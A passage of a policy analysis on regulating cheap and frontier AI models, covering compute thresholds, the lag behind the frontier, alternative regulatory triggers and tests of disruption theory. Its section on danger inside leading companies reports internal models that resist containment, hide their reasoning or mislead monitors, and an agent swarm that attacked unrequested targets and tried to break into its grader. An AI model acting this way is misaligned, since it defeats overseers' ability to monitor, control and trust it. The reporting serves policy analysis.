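where i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts money into operations, and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a converts operations into performance, and depends on algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time. In 2017, training a program to sort a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000. In 2021 it cost $5.

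Each improvement in efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets developers get more performance from the same budget, so those who were already ahead move further on (the performance effect). Because of the performance effect, the largest spenders should still meet new dangers first, though people who worry about cheap models tend to stress the access effect.

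Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on training compute for each new model and another spends $10 million. The larger developer first reaches the danger level for some harm in year 0. Suppose also that chips deliver twice as much computing per dollar every two years, roughly the trend that Pilz and colleagues report, and that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model of a given capability by a factor of about 3.8 each year. For each later year, the table shows what it would have cost in year 0 to train a model as good as each developer's new one.

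| Year | Larger developer ($1 billion) | Smaller developer ($10 million) | Who can reach the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | Larger only |
| 2 | $14.5 billion | $145 million | Larger only |
| 4 | $210 billion | $2.1 billion | Both |

Efficiency doubles about 1.93 times a year on these assumptions, so the smaller developer makes up the hundredfold difference after

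log₂(100) ÷ 1.93 ≈ 3.4 years

By then the larger developer, on the same budget, can train a model that would have cost $100 billion in year 0. The smaller developer always reaches a capability 3.4 years after the larger one, so anyone who tested the larger developer's model in year 0 had that long to prepare. If the larger developer also doubled its spending every two years, the lag would grow by about three months each year.

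The real lag is far shorter. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. On the assumptions above, a lag of that length would mean the leader's budget was only 1.6 to 2.2 times as large. A developer that stays this close on much less money must be getting help that the simple model leaves out.

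Pilz and colleagues discuss several such routes. A leading developer may publish its model's weights, a rival or a foreign state may steal them, and employees take methods with them when they change jobs. Leading developers can also lengthen the lag by keeping their discoveries secret, which they increasingly do. So the model is good evidence for the order of events, but its 3.4-year figure shouldn't be used to plan a response.

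The order has exceptions too. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, a language model from the same period. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they note that tools like AlphaFold could help someone develop biological weapons. Watching the largest training runs would give no warning of that. It would also give no warning if the leading developer missed a dangerous ability in its own model, which Pilz and colleagues consider quite possible without rigorous testing.

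### Absolute and relative danger

A few months' warning helps much more against some harms than others. A danger is absolute if a model that reaches a certain capability can help cause the harm however good other models are. It is relative if the outcome depends on how far the attacker's model trails the defenders' models.

The danger from attacks on software depends largely on how attackers' capabilities compare with defenders'. Suppose a frontier model can find a certain type of flaw in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in July. If software companies use the frontier model to find and repair such flaws by March, and their customers install the repairs by June, attackers using the open-weight model will be too late to exploit them. The next frontier model finds subtler flaws, and defenders again use it first. As long as defenders can find flaws, repair them and install the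 repairs before open-weight models catch up, attackers can keep improving without gaining the advantage.

Events in autumn 2026 tested this hope. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that defenders hurried to repair. The people responding were overstretched, which Lambert took as a sign of "the system working". But AI companies' lead doesn't help defenders who can't use their models. The programmer antirez points out that many volunteers who maintain open-source software are outside the restricted programmes that offer the strongest models for security work. They miss flaws they could have found, while attackers can fine-tune open-weight models for this purpose.

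A pathogen is closer to an absolute danger. Suppose a frontier model becomes able in January to guide an untrained person through making one, and an open-weight model can do so in July. The frontier model will be better still by July, but the pathogen will be just as deadly. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that the biological capabilities of today's models will be just as deadly in 2035. He speculates about what those capabilities are, but his reasoning holds for any model that reaches the danger level, because its weights stay available once published.

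Few harms are purely one or the other. Better models may speed up the search for vaccines, and an attacker still needs materials and equipment. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder an attacker whatever model they had used. These measures raise the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, but they depend on suppliers and laboratories, and faster progress at the frontier doesn't automatically put them in place.

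If the danger is relative, it makes sense to watch the frontier, keep defenders ahead and give them access to the best models. Rules for cheap models add little, and slowing the frontier could let attackers catch up. If the danger is absolute, watching the frontier gives governments one warning, and they have only until cheaper models catch up to act on it. After that, they have to control the cheaper models or the other things an attacker needs. The dispute over the forum post that criticised Kokotajlo depends largely on this distinction, because his reply treats biological weapons as a relative danger.

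### Danger inside the leading companies

Some writers in 2026 went further and argued that frontier models could pose the gravest danger even if their capabilities never spread. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems until no one can contain them. According to the post, current open-weight models are not intelligent enough for this and cannot work on their own for long enough, and the companies that might use them lack the computing power for the research. The author therefore wants governments to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open-weight models. The author discloses working for a company that serves such models, so the conclusion suits their employer.

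Mills gives some support to the claim that the strongest systems have not been released to the public. More than two dozen sources told her that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind a cyberattack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

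A model used only inside the company that built it has no customers, so a rule based on the number of users or on harm already seen among the public would miss it. A compute threshold can cover such a model as soon as training begins. This is perhaps the best argument for keeping compute as a trigger for regulation, though it was weaker in 2024, when the most capable models were generally released to the public.

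The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

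The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses instead that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The evidence makes some acceleration likely but doesn't show that it will become a runaway process.

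Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asked for limits on his own industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

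In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) starts from a more hostile position but reaches a similar view of whom to regulate. The leading companies intend to hand most of their research to AI, leaving people less and less to oversee, so Piper would regulate those spending billions on it.

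If AI speeds up research mainly at the companies that own the best models, the lag may grow. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, suggesting that leaders could use automated workers to raise their own compute efficiency. Kembery's slipstream effect could instead shrink the lag, since methods discovered at the frontier could make training cheaper for everyone. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how long the leaders can keep those methods to themselves, and Anthropic's redactions show that it is trying to do so.

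These arguments give good reason to put the leading companies first, but much less reason to ignore everyone else. A criminal can use an open-weight model for fraud or hacking without any self-improvement taking place. Pilz and colleagues also point out that if models above some level of capability are inherently uncontrollable, falling costs will eventually let more developers build one, even if the leading companies hold back.

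### Acting within the lag

A warning helps only if someone acts on it before cheaper models catch up, and legislatures rarely move that quickly. The EU's AI Act was in force for two years before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight developers could have matched the frontier several times in that period.

The warning may also be hard to interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Mills's sources said that some advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading account of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was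 low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If a company and an outside evaluator with unusual access can disagree about whether models have crossed such a threshold, a regulator with less access will struggle to tell.

Defenders of the frontier-first approach reply that most useful responses don't need a new law. Software companies can repair flaws within weeks, and a government that already has the necessary powers can use them at once. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. Frontier rules can lengthen this period, because better security makes theft harder and a developer that tests its model before publishing the weights can decide not to publish them. Publishing the weights ends the period immediately. Without tests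 at the frontier, governments might first learn of a new dangerous ability when someone used it.

That reply works well for software flaws, where defenders can use the lag again each time the frontier moves. It is weaker for pathogens. If DNA suppliers have no system for screening orders when a frontier model first reaches the danger level, governments are unlikely to get one working everywhere in four to seven months.

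## The case for a trigger other than compute

Some critics accept that a few developers or models need closer oversight, but think a count of training operations is a poor way to choose them. They would base oversight on the developer's size, the capabilities a model shows in tests, or how much business it brings in. Most were not trying to catch cheap entrants. Their proposals would catch them earlier than a compute threshold in some cases, and much later or never in others.

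### The incentive to use less compute

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out that compute is a cost, so AI companies look for ways to use less of it even without a law. A compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. He contrasted this with American banking law, which treats banks differently according to how much capital they hold. That rule also distorts incentives, but banks generally want to grow, whereas AI companies want to keep their computing bills down.

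The incentive to stay under a compute threshold matters most to developers already close to it. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP can get under California's threshold of 10^26 by cutting about a tenth of its compute, while one planning 10^27 would have to cut nine-tenths and would probably lose its place at the frontier. The leading developers have not held back so far. Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation, which also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the threshold changes behaviour, the most likely sign would be a cluster of models just below it from second-tier firms.

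Ball also argued that if a government keeps raising the threshold to match the frontier, the law covers only the largest firms, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. But if it leaves the threshold alone, rules meant for a handful of companies end up covering much of the industry. He concluded that governments should rely on existing law and voluntary standards instead of using compute to trigger regulation, though they might keep it for reporting.

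### Regulating the developer

A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed a replacement in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggest that the law cover large AI developers rather than particular models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, counting only work towards broadly capable models. The figure is an illustration, and they would also consider a test based on compute spending alone. Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, sets a threshold about a third as high per year, at $1 billion over 36 months, counting affiliates.

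The first argument for another trigger is that training compute no longer tracks capability closely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Such models also do better when they have longer to think, which training compute doesn't measure.

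Counting training compute is also getting harder. The European guidelines settle some of the questions, such as how to treat synthetic data, but an American state could settle them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another. Other questions have no obvious answer. A model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor that stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the successor because a covered model found the design, and what should happen if human researchers did half the work.

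Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper reason is that some dangers come from the company rather than any one model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models as a team. It might also have a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with it, and create a risk by using the two together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time.

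For a large developer's cheap models, this trigger takes effect sooner than a compute threshold, because the rules reach everything the company builds. They would have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, for example. For a small developer it usually takes effect later, and a rough conversion of spending into compute shows how much later. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) estimates that as much as 90 per cent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. If the share is 90 per cent, a firm that spends $1 billion on a model puts about $100 million into the final run, which buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's price. The billion-dollar line is therefore not far from California's threshold. An entrant that spends a tenth as much would train its model with about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to cross the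 EU's threshold while staying below the billion-dollar line.

The gap should widen over time. A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective only as methods improve, while a fixed spending threshold also becomes less effective as chips get cheaper. At the rates that Ho and colleagues and Pilz and colleagues report, a developer could reach the same capability after three years with a twentieth of the compute and about one fifty-fifth of the money. Salaries don't fall like this, so the true difference is smaller, but it still favours the entrant.

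Ball's argument about incentives also applies to the research-spending trigger he proposes, since research spending is as much a cost as compute is. That trigger is harder to avoid, though, because a developer can't fall below the threshold by moving work from one stage of training to another. A developer might still split its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long known how to see through such arrangements, and that any attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Distillation is a harder problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the stronger "teacher" model towards the total, but a plain reading of the Carnegie text would leave out what a rival spent on the teacher, because the start-up distilling from it did not spend that money.

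Ball and Ramakrishnan take under-inclusion more seriously than evasion. They imagine a future in which models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and admit that they have no "very good answer" to how the law should treat such models. A second set of company-based rules might work if only a manageable number of firms built them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail anyway without international cooperation. They would rather spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. They reply to the objection that the largest developers will pose risks of their own even in that world, so company-based rules will still be necessary. That is a good defence of regulating large companies, but in making it they concede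 that such rules can miss dangerous models from developers that spend far less.

Congress has so far added money tests to a compute threshold instead of replacing it. Under the July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer is "large" if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large", and needs an assessment by a licensed outside body, when those dollar figures reach $5 billion and $10 billion. A developer has to meet every test, so the money tests can only shrink the group that the compute threshold covers. The regulator could raise any of these figures but not lower them, even if dangerous capability came to need less compute or money. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised bill.

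### Regulating what a model can do

A capability trigger brings a model under the rules when tests show that it has reached a danger level, however little its developer spent. If someone tested every model properly before release, this trigger would catch a dangerous cheap model at least as early as any other. Kevin Frazier of Texas Law sees the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, as evidence that far more people can now reach the frontier. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, he proposes controls on particular abilities that create new threats. For biological design, these include supervised access to tools and continuous monitoring of what open-source models can do.

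The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common way to do this, in which the statute sets a general definition and an agency fills in the technical details. But the Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to stay small and close to the frontier. That can conflict with defining it by dangerous capabilities, because a definition that moves with the frontier would drop older models that can still help someone make a pathogen.

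Some developers already voluntarily tie their duties to a model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most describe capability levels that would pose a severe risk, and the company compares its test results with those levels to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. This works because each company has already agreed to test its own models. None of the 12 companies is Chinese, so DeepSeek is not included.

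Bills before Congress would assign testing to someone other than the developer. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before its developer used it even internally, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would make developers of frontier models report dangerous capabilities. All these duties apply to "frontier" or "advanced" models, so another test is needed first to identify those models.

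Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds this circularity in the EU's AI Act. In principle, evaluations can show that a model has high-impact capabilities whatever its training compute. But the Act does not specify which of the many general-purpose models the Commission should evaluate, and the Commission's AI Office has limited staff. Caputo therefore predicted that the compute threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. The Commission's later guidelines, which tie notification to compute, support his prediction.

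Capability triggers also create an incentive problem, which may be worse than the one Ball found in compute thresholds. If a developer takes on new duties when it discovers that its model is dangerous, it has a reason not to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. They add that dangerous tendencies may emerge during training, when testing is hardest. In a footnote, however, they allow that a cautiously drafted law might reasonably cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities.

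The usual reply to the circularity is to make the first round of testing cheap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better automated tests could flag worrying models before anyone pays for a full assessment. As an invented example, suppose developers release 5,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and a full assessment costs $500,000. Assessing every model would cost $2.5 billion. If an automated test cost $1,000 per model and flagged 90 per cent of dangerous models and 2 per cent of harmless ones, it would pick out about 109 models, nine of them dangerous. Testing all 5,000 models and fully assessing those 109 would cost about $60 million. This would still miss one dangerous model, and the result depends on the automated test being that accurate.

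Caputo suggests several ways to get models into the first round of testing. Regulators could test similar models as a group. They could offer free evaluations and a safety accreditation that attracts customers or lowers insurance costs, which would remove part of developers' reason to avoid testing. They could also require developers to report training on certain sensitive data, such as biological research data, which would cover specialised models that use little compute. Open-weight models are in one way the easiest to include, because anyone can download and test them without the developer's help. But a capability trigger protects against dangerous open-weight models only if they are tested before release.

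The institutions needed to run a capability trigger barely exist yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises one frontier developer's proposals for regulation, mainly for leaving the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessing organisations largely for the government to work out. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) accepts training compute as a workable proxy but calls for definitions that are more dynamic and more focused on capability. Until someone builds a cheap and reliable first test, a capability trigger will catch a cheap model only if somebody already suspects it.

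### Revenue and use

Appenzeller and Perault make the fullest case for revenue thresholds. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investment firm that backs technology start-ups and stands to gain if they avoid the cost of complying with AI laws. Appenzeller and Perault openly want this outcome, and call the start-ups "Little Tech".

Appenzeller and Perault's best argument concerns models that several companies built in turn. DeepSeek made one of its models by fine-tuning Llama-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about a million worked examples of reasoning from a DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and that all the research behind the model, at both companies, cost close to $1 billion. The low figure is plausible. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens each, the run took 6 × 70 billion × 2 billion, or about 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs around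 $590 at Heim and Koessler's price. A regulator could therefore put the model's cost anywhere from under $1,000 to close to $1 billion, depending on what it counted, while a company's revenue is much easier to establish.

They also argue that a firm with large revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, while one that has only raised and spent a lot of money may not be able to. Ball's objection doesn't apply to revenue, because companies want more of it. Their argument that compute thresholds go out of date is weaker than it looks, because their example is a limit on model size, not training compute. In 2023, the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring approval for models with more than a billion parameters.

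They suggest borrowing a $550 billion cutoff from an earlier competition bill, and say a Texas proposal of $100 billion in revenue would still separate large firms from small. Either cutoff would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. They object to a Colorado proposal of $5 million because it would cover many start-ups.

A revenue threshold would cover a rich company's small models sooner than a compute threshold does. But it would cover a low-budget entrant later, because sales come after release, and it might never cover a developer that gives its model away. Suppose a firm with $20 million in annual revenue publishes the weights of a model that has reached the danger level. Thousands of businesses may build products on it, and criminals may fine-tune it, but the firm receives none of the money they make. Its revenue therefore stays below any threshold high enough to exempt start-ups.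 If Meta or Google published the same weights, the rules would apply because of their advertising revenue.

A threshold based on user numbers can also miss open-weight models. Ball's draft statute would require a developer with 25 million monthly users to publish a document on how its model should behave, if minors might foreseeably use its products. It defines a user as someone in the United States who logs in to the developer's system or sends it a request through a programming interface. A person who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer does neither, so a widely used open-weight model could have no users under this definition.

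The obvious objection to a revenue threshold is that a model's danger has nothing to do with its developer's sales. Appenzeller and Perault would answer that thresholds based on "math and money" miss the harms that the law is meant to prevent, and that regulation should deal with how people use AI. Their revenue threshold is also based on money, but its purpose is to exempt low-cost entrants that can't bear the cost of compliance, not to find dangerous models.

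A law could instead impose duties on particular uses of AI, whatever the model. It would then cover a cheap model as soon as a business used it for a regulated purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such laws burden far too many people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. On their reading, a company above the small-business limit might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Advocates of use-based rules reply that their approach leaves developers free to experiment without licences or technical standards. Neither side expects criminals to comply with these duties. Fraud is already illegal with any model, and a use-based law lets the police act once someone has committed it,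 but it requires nobody to find out beforehand what a freely downloadable model can do.

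## How often cheap entrants overtake incumbents

Christensen built his theory of disruption from cases in which a cheaper, inferior product won. Forecasting with it also requires knowing how often such products lose, and whether the winners won for the reasons he gave. Most researchers who have checked conclude that cheap entrants overtake leading firms much less often than his books imply. This matters more for predicting which AI companies will survive than for oversight, because a cheap model can become dangerous even if its developer never overtakes a leading firm.

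### Seventy-seven examples of disruption

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh published the best-known test of disruption theory in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015. They took 77 examples of disruption from Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* and from *The Innovator's Solution*, which he wrote with Michael Raynor. For each example they questioned at least one expert, often a historian of the industry or a business professor. They did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation, so that the theory would not influence the answers.

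They reduced the theory to four elements and asked whether each was present:

| Element | What the expert had to confirm | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Sustaining innovation | Established firms were already improving their products | 53 |
| Overshoot | The products improved faster than most customers could absorb | 17 |
| Ability to respond | Established firms could have made a simpler, cheaper and profitable product, and no law or contract stopped them | 47 |
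| Displacement | Leading firms floundered as a result of the new product | 48 |

Only seven of the 77 cases, including Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks, had all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, four or five cases would have all four by chance (77 × 0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62 ≈ 4.4), so seven is little evidence that the elements tend to occur together.

Overshoot was the element most often missing. Computer animation replaced hand drawing because drawing cost too much, not because hand-drawn films were better than audiences needed. Christensen thought endoscopy had disrupted open surgery, but a doctor wondered what overshoot would mean there: "too little risk of death?" King and Baatartogtokh expected to find plenty of overshoot in computing, but the experts in that field mostly disagreed too. Users of local networks found uses for extra bandwidth as fast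 as it arrived, and Apple used the first Macintosh's powerful processor to make computers easier for beginners.

The wording of the question may have lowered this count. The question was whether products had exceeded what *most* customers needed, but a low-end entrant needs only the least demanding customers at first. Even on a generous reading, a great many more of the 60 cases would have to count as overshoot before it looked normal.

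In 30 cases the experts doubted that the established firms could have responded. The law limited some of them. American law schools risk their accreditation if they teach too many hours online, and until 1978 airlines could not compete on price. Other firms lacked the skills, since running a sawmill does little to prepare a firm to make plastics. In 29 cases the leading firms did not flounder. Department stores, for example, carried on alongside mail-order catalogues.

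Where leading firms did fall, King and Baatartogtokh often found an ordinary explanation. Traditional steel companies, which lost ground to minimills in one of Christensen's main examples, owed pensions and health care to a growing number of retired workers. In at least 40 per cent of the cases, changing conditions increased the advantage of size, so only a few firms of any kind could survive. In at least 30 per cent, newcomers outnumbered incumbents. If ten established firms and ninety newcomers each try one business model, and each is equally likely to find the best one, a newcomer wins nine times out of ten even though no incumbent has made a mistake.

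Christensen's forecasts are a harder test of his theory than his case histories, because he could not choose them with hindsight. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower suggested that disk-drive makers who stayed with the 2.5-inch format would lose to makers of 1.8-inch drives. When Gary Marks, a vice-president at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in print, they told him he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Twenty years later nobody made 1.8-inch drives, and the larger formats dominated. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging. Instead the older methods improved quickly, magnetic resonance imaging arrived, and ultrasound ended up being used for specialised purposes such as prenatal care.

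Christensen co-wrote a teaching case about a start-up that bet its future on his theory of disruption. The start-up had designed a camera as thin as a credit card and hoped the big manufacturers would ignore the product because it was disruptive. One of them noticed, released a better product and drove the start-up from the market.

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore had already checked several of the histories for *The New Yorker* in 2014 and found them weak in multiple ways, according to *Deflating Disruption Theory*, an account from the Tuck School of Business, where King taught.

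Christensen's supporters replied that King and Baatartogtokh had tested a caricature of the theory. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), a set of responses to the study, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The objection about numbers is fair, because most of the counts in the table rest on one person's judgement of each case. When two experts disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh used a rule that favoured the theory, but with so few experts per case it can rarely have mattered.

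In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, the economist Joshua Gans objected to how the cases were judged. He would drop the 24 in which the established firms weren't improving anything, because Christensen set out to explain why well-run firms fail. He would also ignore overshoot, a "side-show" in his view, because a company can give its present customers what they want and still lose to an entrant. He would then count how many of the other 53 cases ended in failure, which is a stricter standard than floundering. The totals in the table imply that between 24 and 48 of them ended in floundering. Baatartogtokh replied in the comments that overshoot is what leaves part of the market open to an entrant, and that Christensen and Raynor had picked all 77 cases themselves.

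That last point makes the result hard to dismiss, because a theory's own showcase examples should fit it better than other cases do.

### Thirty-six technologies, winners and losers

Examples picked by a theory's supporters cannot show how often cheap products fail. In *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), a sympathetic critique, Erwin Danneels noted that all of Christensen's case studies concerned technologies that succeeded, though many promising ones fail, such as the Iridium satellite phone.

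Danneels also thought that Christensen had never given clear criteria for what makes a technology disruptive. Most of Christensen's examples started as cheap, inferior products at the bottom of the market. But Amazon started in the mainstream book market, digital cameras cost more to buy than film cameras, and DVDs had a better picture than videotape from the start. If people call a technology disruptive only once it has displaced a leading firm, the claim that disruptive technologies displace leading firms is true by definition and can't be tested. Danneels suggested following a complete set of technologies over several decades.

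*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) tracked every technology that any firm had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. It followed 36 technologies, for about 50 years on average.

They defined their terms by features that an observer can see when the technology arrives. A technology is a way of meeting a need that rests on its own scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs are different technologies. Each market has a primary dimension of performance, such as resolution for monitors. A new technology makes a "lower attack" if it enters the market performing worse than the dominant technology on that dimension, and an "upper attack" if it enters performing better. Disruption can then happen in three ways:

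- In technology disruption, the new technology overtakes the dominant one in performance.
- In firm disruption, a firm selling the new technology gains a larger market share than the biggest firm selling the old one.
- In demand disruption, products using the new technology outsell those using the old.

Of the 36 technologies, 17 made lower attacks, meaning they were inferior to the dominant technology when they entered the market. Entrants introduced eight of these and established firms nine. Only two of the 17 were cheaper than the dominant technology when they arrived.

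To find out what makes disruption more likely, Sood and Tellis used a hazard model. The hazard is the rate at which an event happens in a given year among the cases where it could still happen. For firm disruption the model is, in outline:

ln h(t) = b(t) + β₁E + β₂L + β₃S + β₄C + β₅O + β₆P + λ

h(t) is the hazard t years into the period of risk, and b(t) is the part that depends only on time. E, L, S and C equal 1 if the technology came from an entrant, made a lower attack, came from a small new firm, or was cheaper on arrival, and 0 otherwise. O is its order of arrival in the market, P is its percentage improvement over the previous year, and λ represents unobserved factors. The researchers estimated a similar equation for technology disruption but omitted L, because a technology that makes a lower attack starts behind by definition.

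Because the left side is a logarithm, each factor multiplies the hazard. If β₁ were −0.7, for example, coming from an entrant would multiply the hazard by e^−0.7, or about one half. Halving a 2 per cent annual chance of disruption lowers the chance over 50 years from about 64 per cent to about 40 per cent.

Two of the results contradict Christensen. Technologies from entrants were less likely to cause either kind of disruption than those from established firms, and a lower attack made firm disruption less likely. Technologies that were cheaper on arrival were more likely to cause either kind, which supports him. The 2011 journal version of *Demystifying Disruption* reports the same findings on entrants and lower attacks.

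The finding on lower attacks is weaker than it seems. The percentages that Sood and Tellis give imply only eight firm disruptions in the whole sample. Lower attacks account for five of them, out of 17 technologies, and upper attacks for three, out of 19. So before any adjustment, technologies that started behind were more likely to disrupt a leading firm. The sign reverses only after the model controls for price, size and other variables, and eight events are too few to support much adjustment.

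Their figures also give a rough rate for the classic story, in which an entrant disrupts an incumbent with an inferior product. Entrants launched eight technologies that were inferior at first, and these caused two of the eight firm disruptions in the sample. That is a rate of about one in four, close to the 22 per cent for all technologies in the sample. Entrants with inferior products could therefore disrupt a firm, but they had no special advantage.

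Low-end disruption centres on a product that is both worse and cheaper than the incumbent's. Such products were very rare among the 36 technologies but are common among AI models. This difference helps cheap AI models, because a low price on arrival is the only feature of Christensen's account that Sood and Tellis found to raise the hazard of disruption.

Sood and Tellis also define a technology broadly, so their data leave out many cases in which one design replaced another. Floppy disks and hard disks count as one technology because both store data magnetically. The 8-inch and 5.25-inch drives in Christensen's best-known example therefore count as one technology too, and the data don't include the smaller drive's replacement of the larger one. Nearly all of today's language models, cheap or expensive, would also count as one technology. Sood and Tellis acknowledge that changes in design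 or business model might have disruptive effects that they did not measure.

### Disk drives, firm by firm

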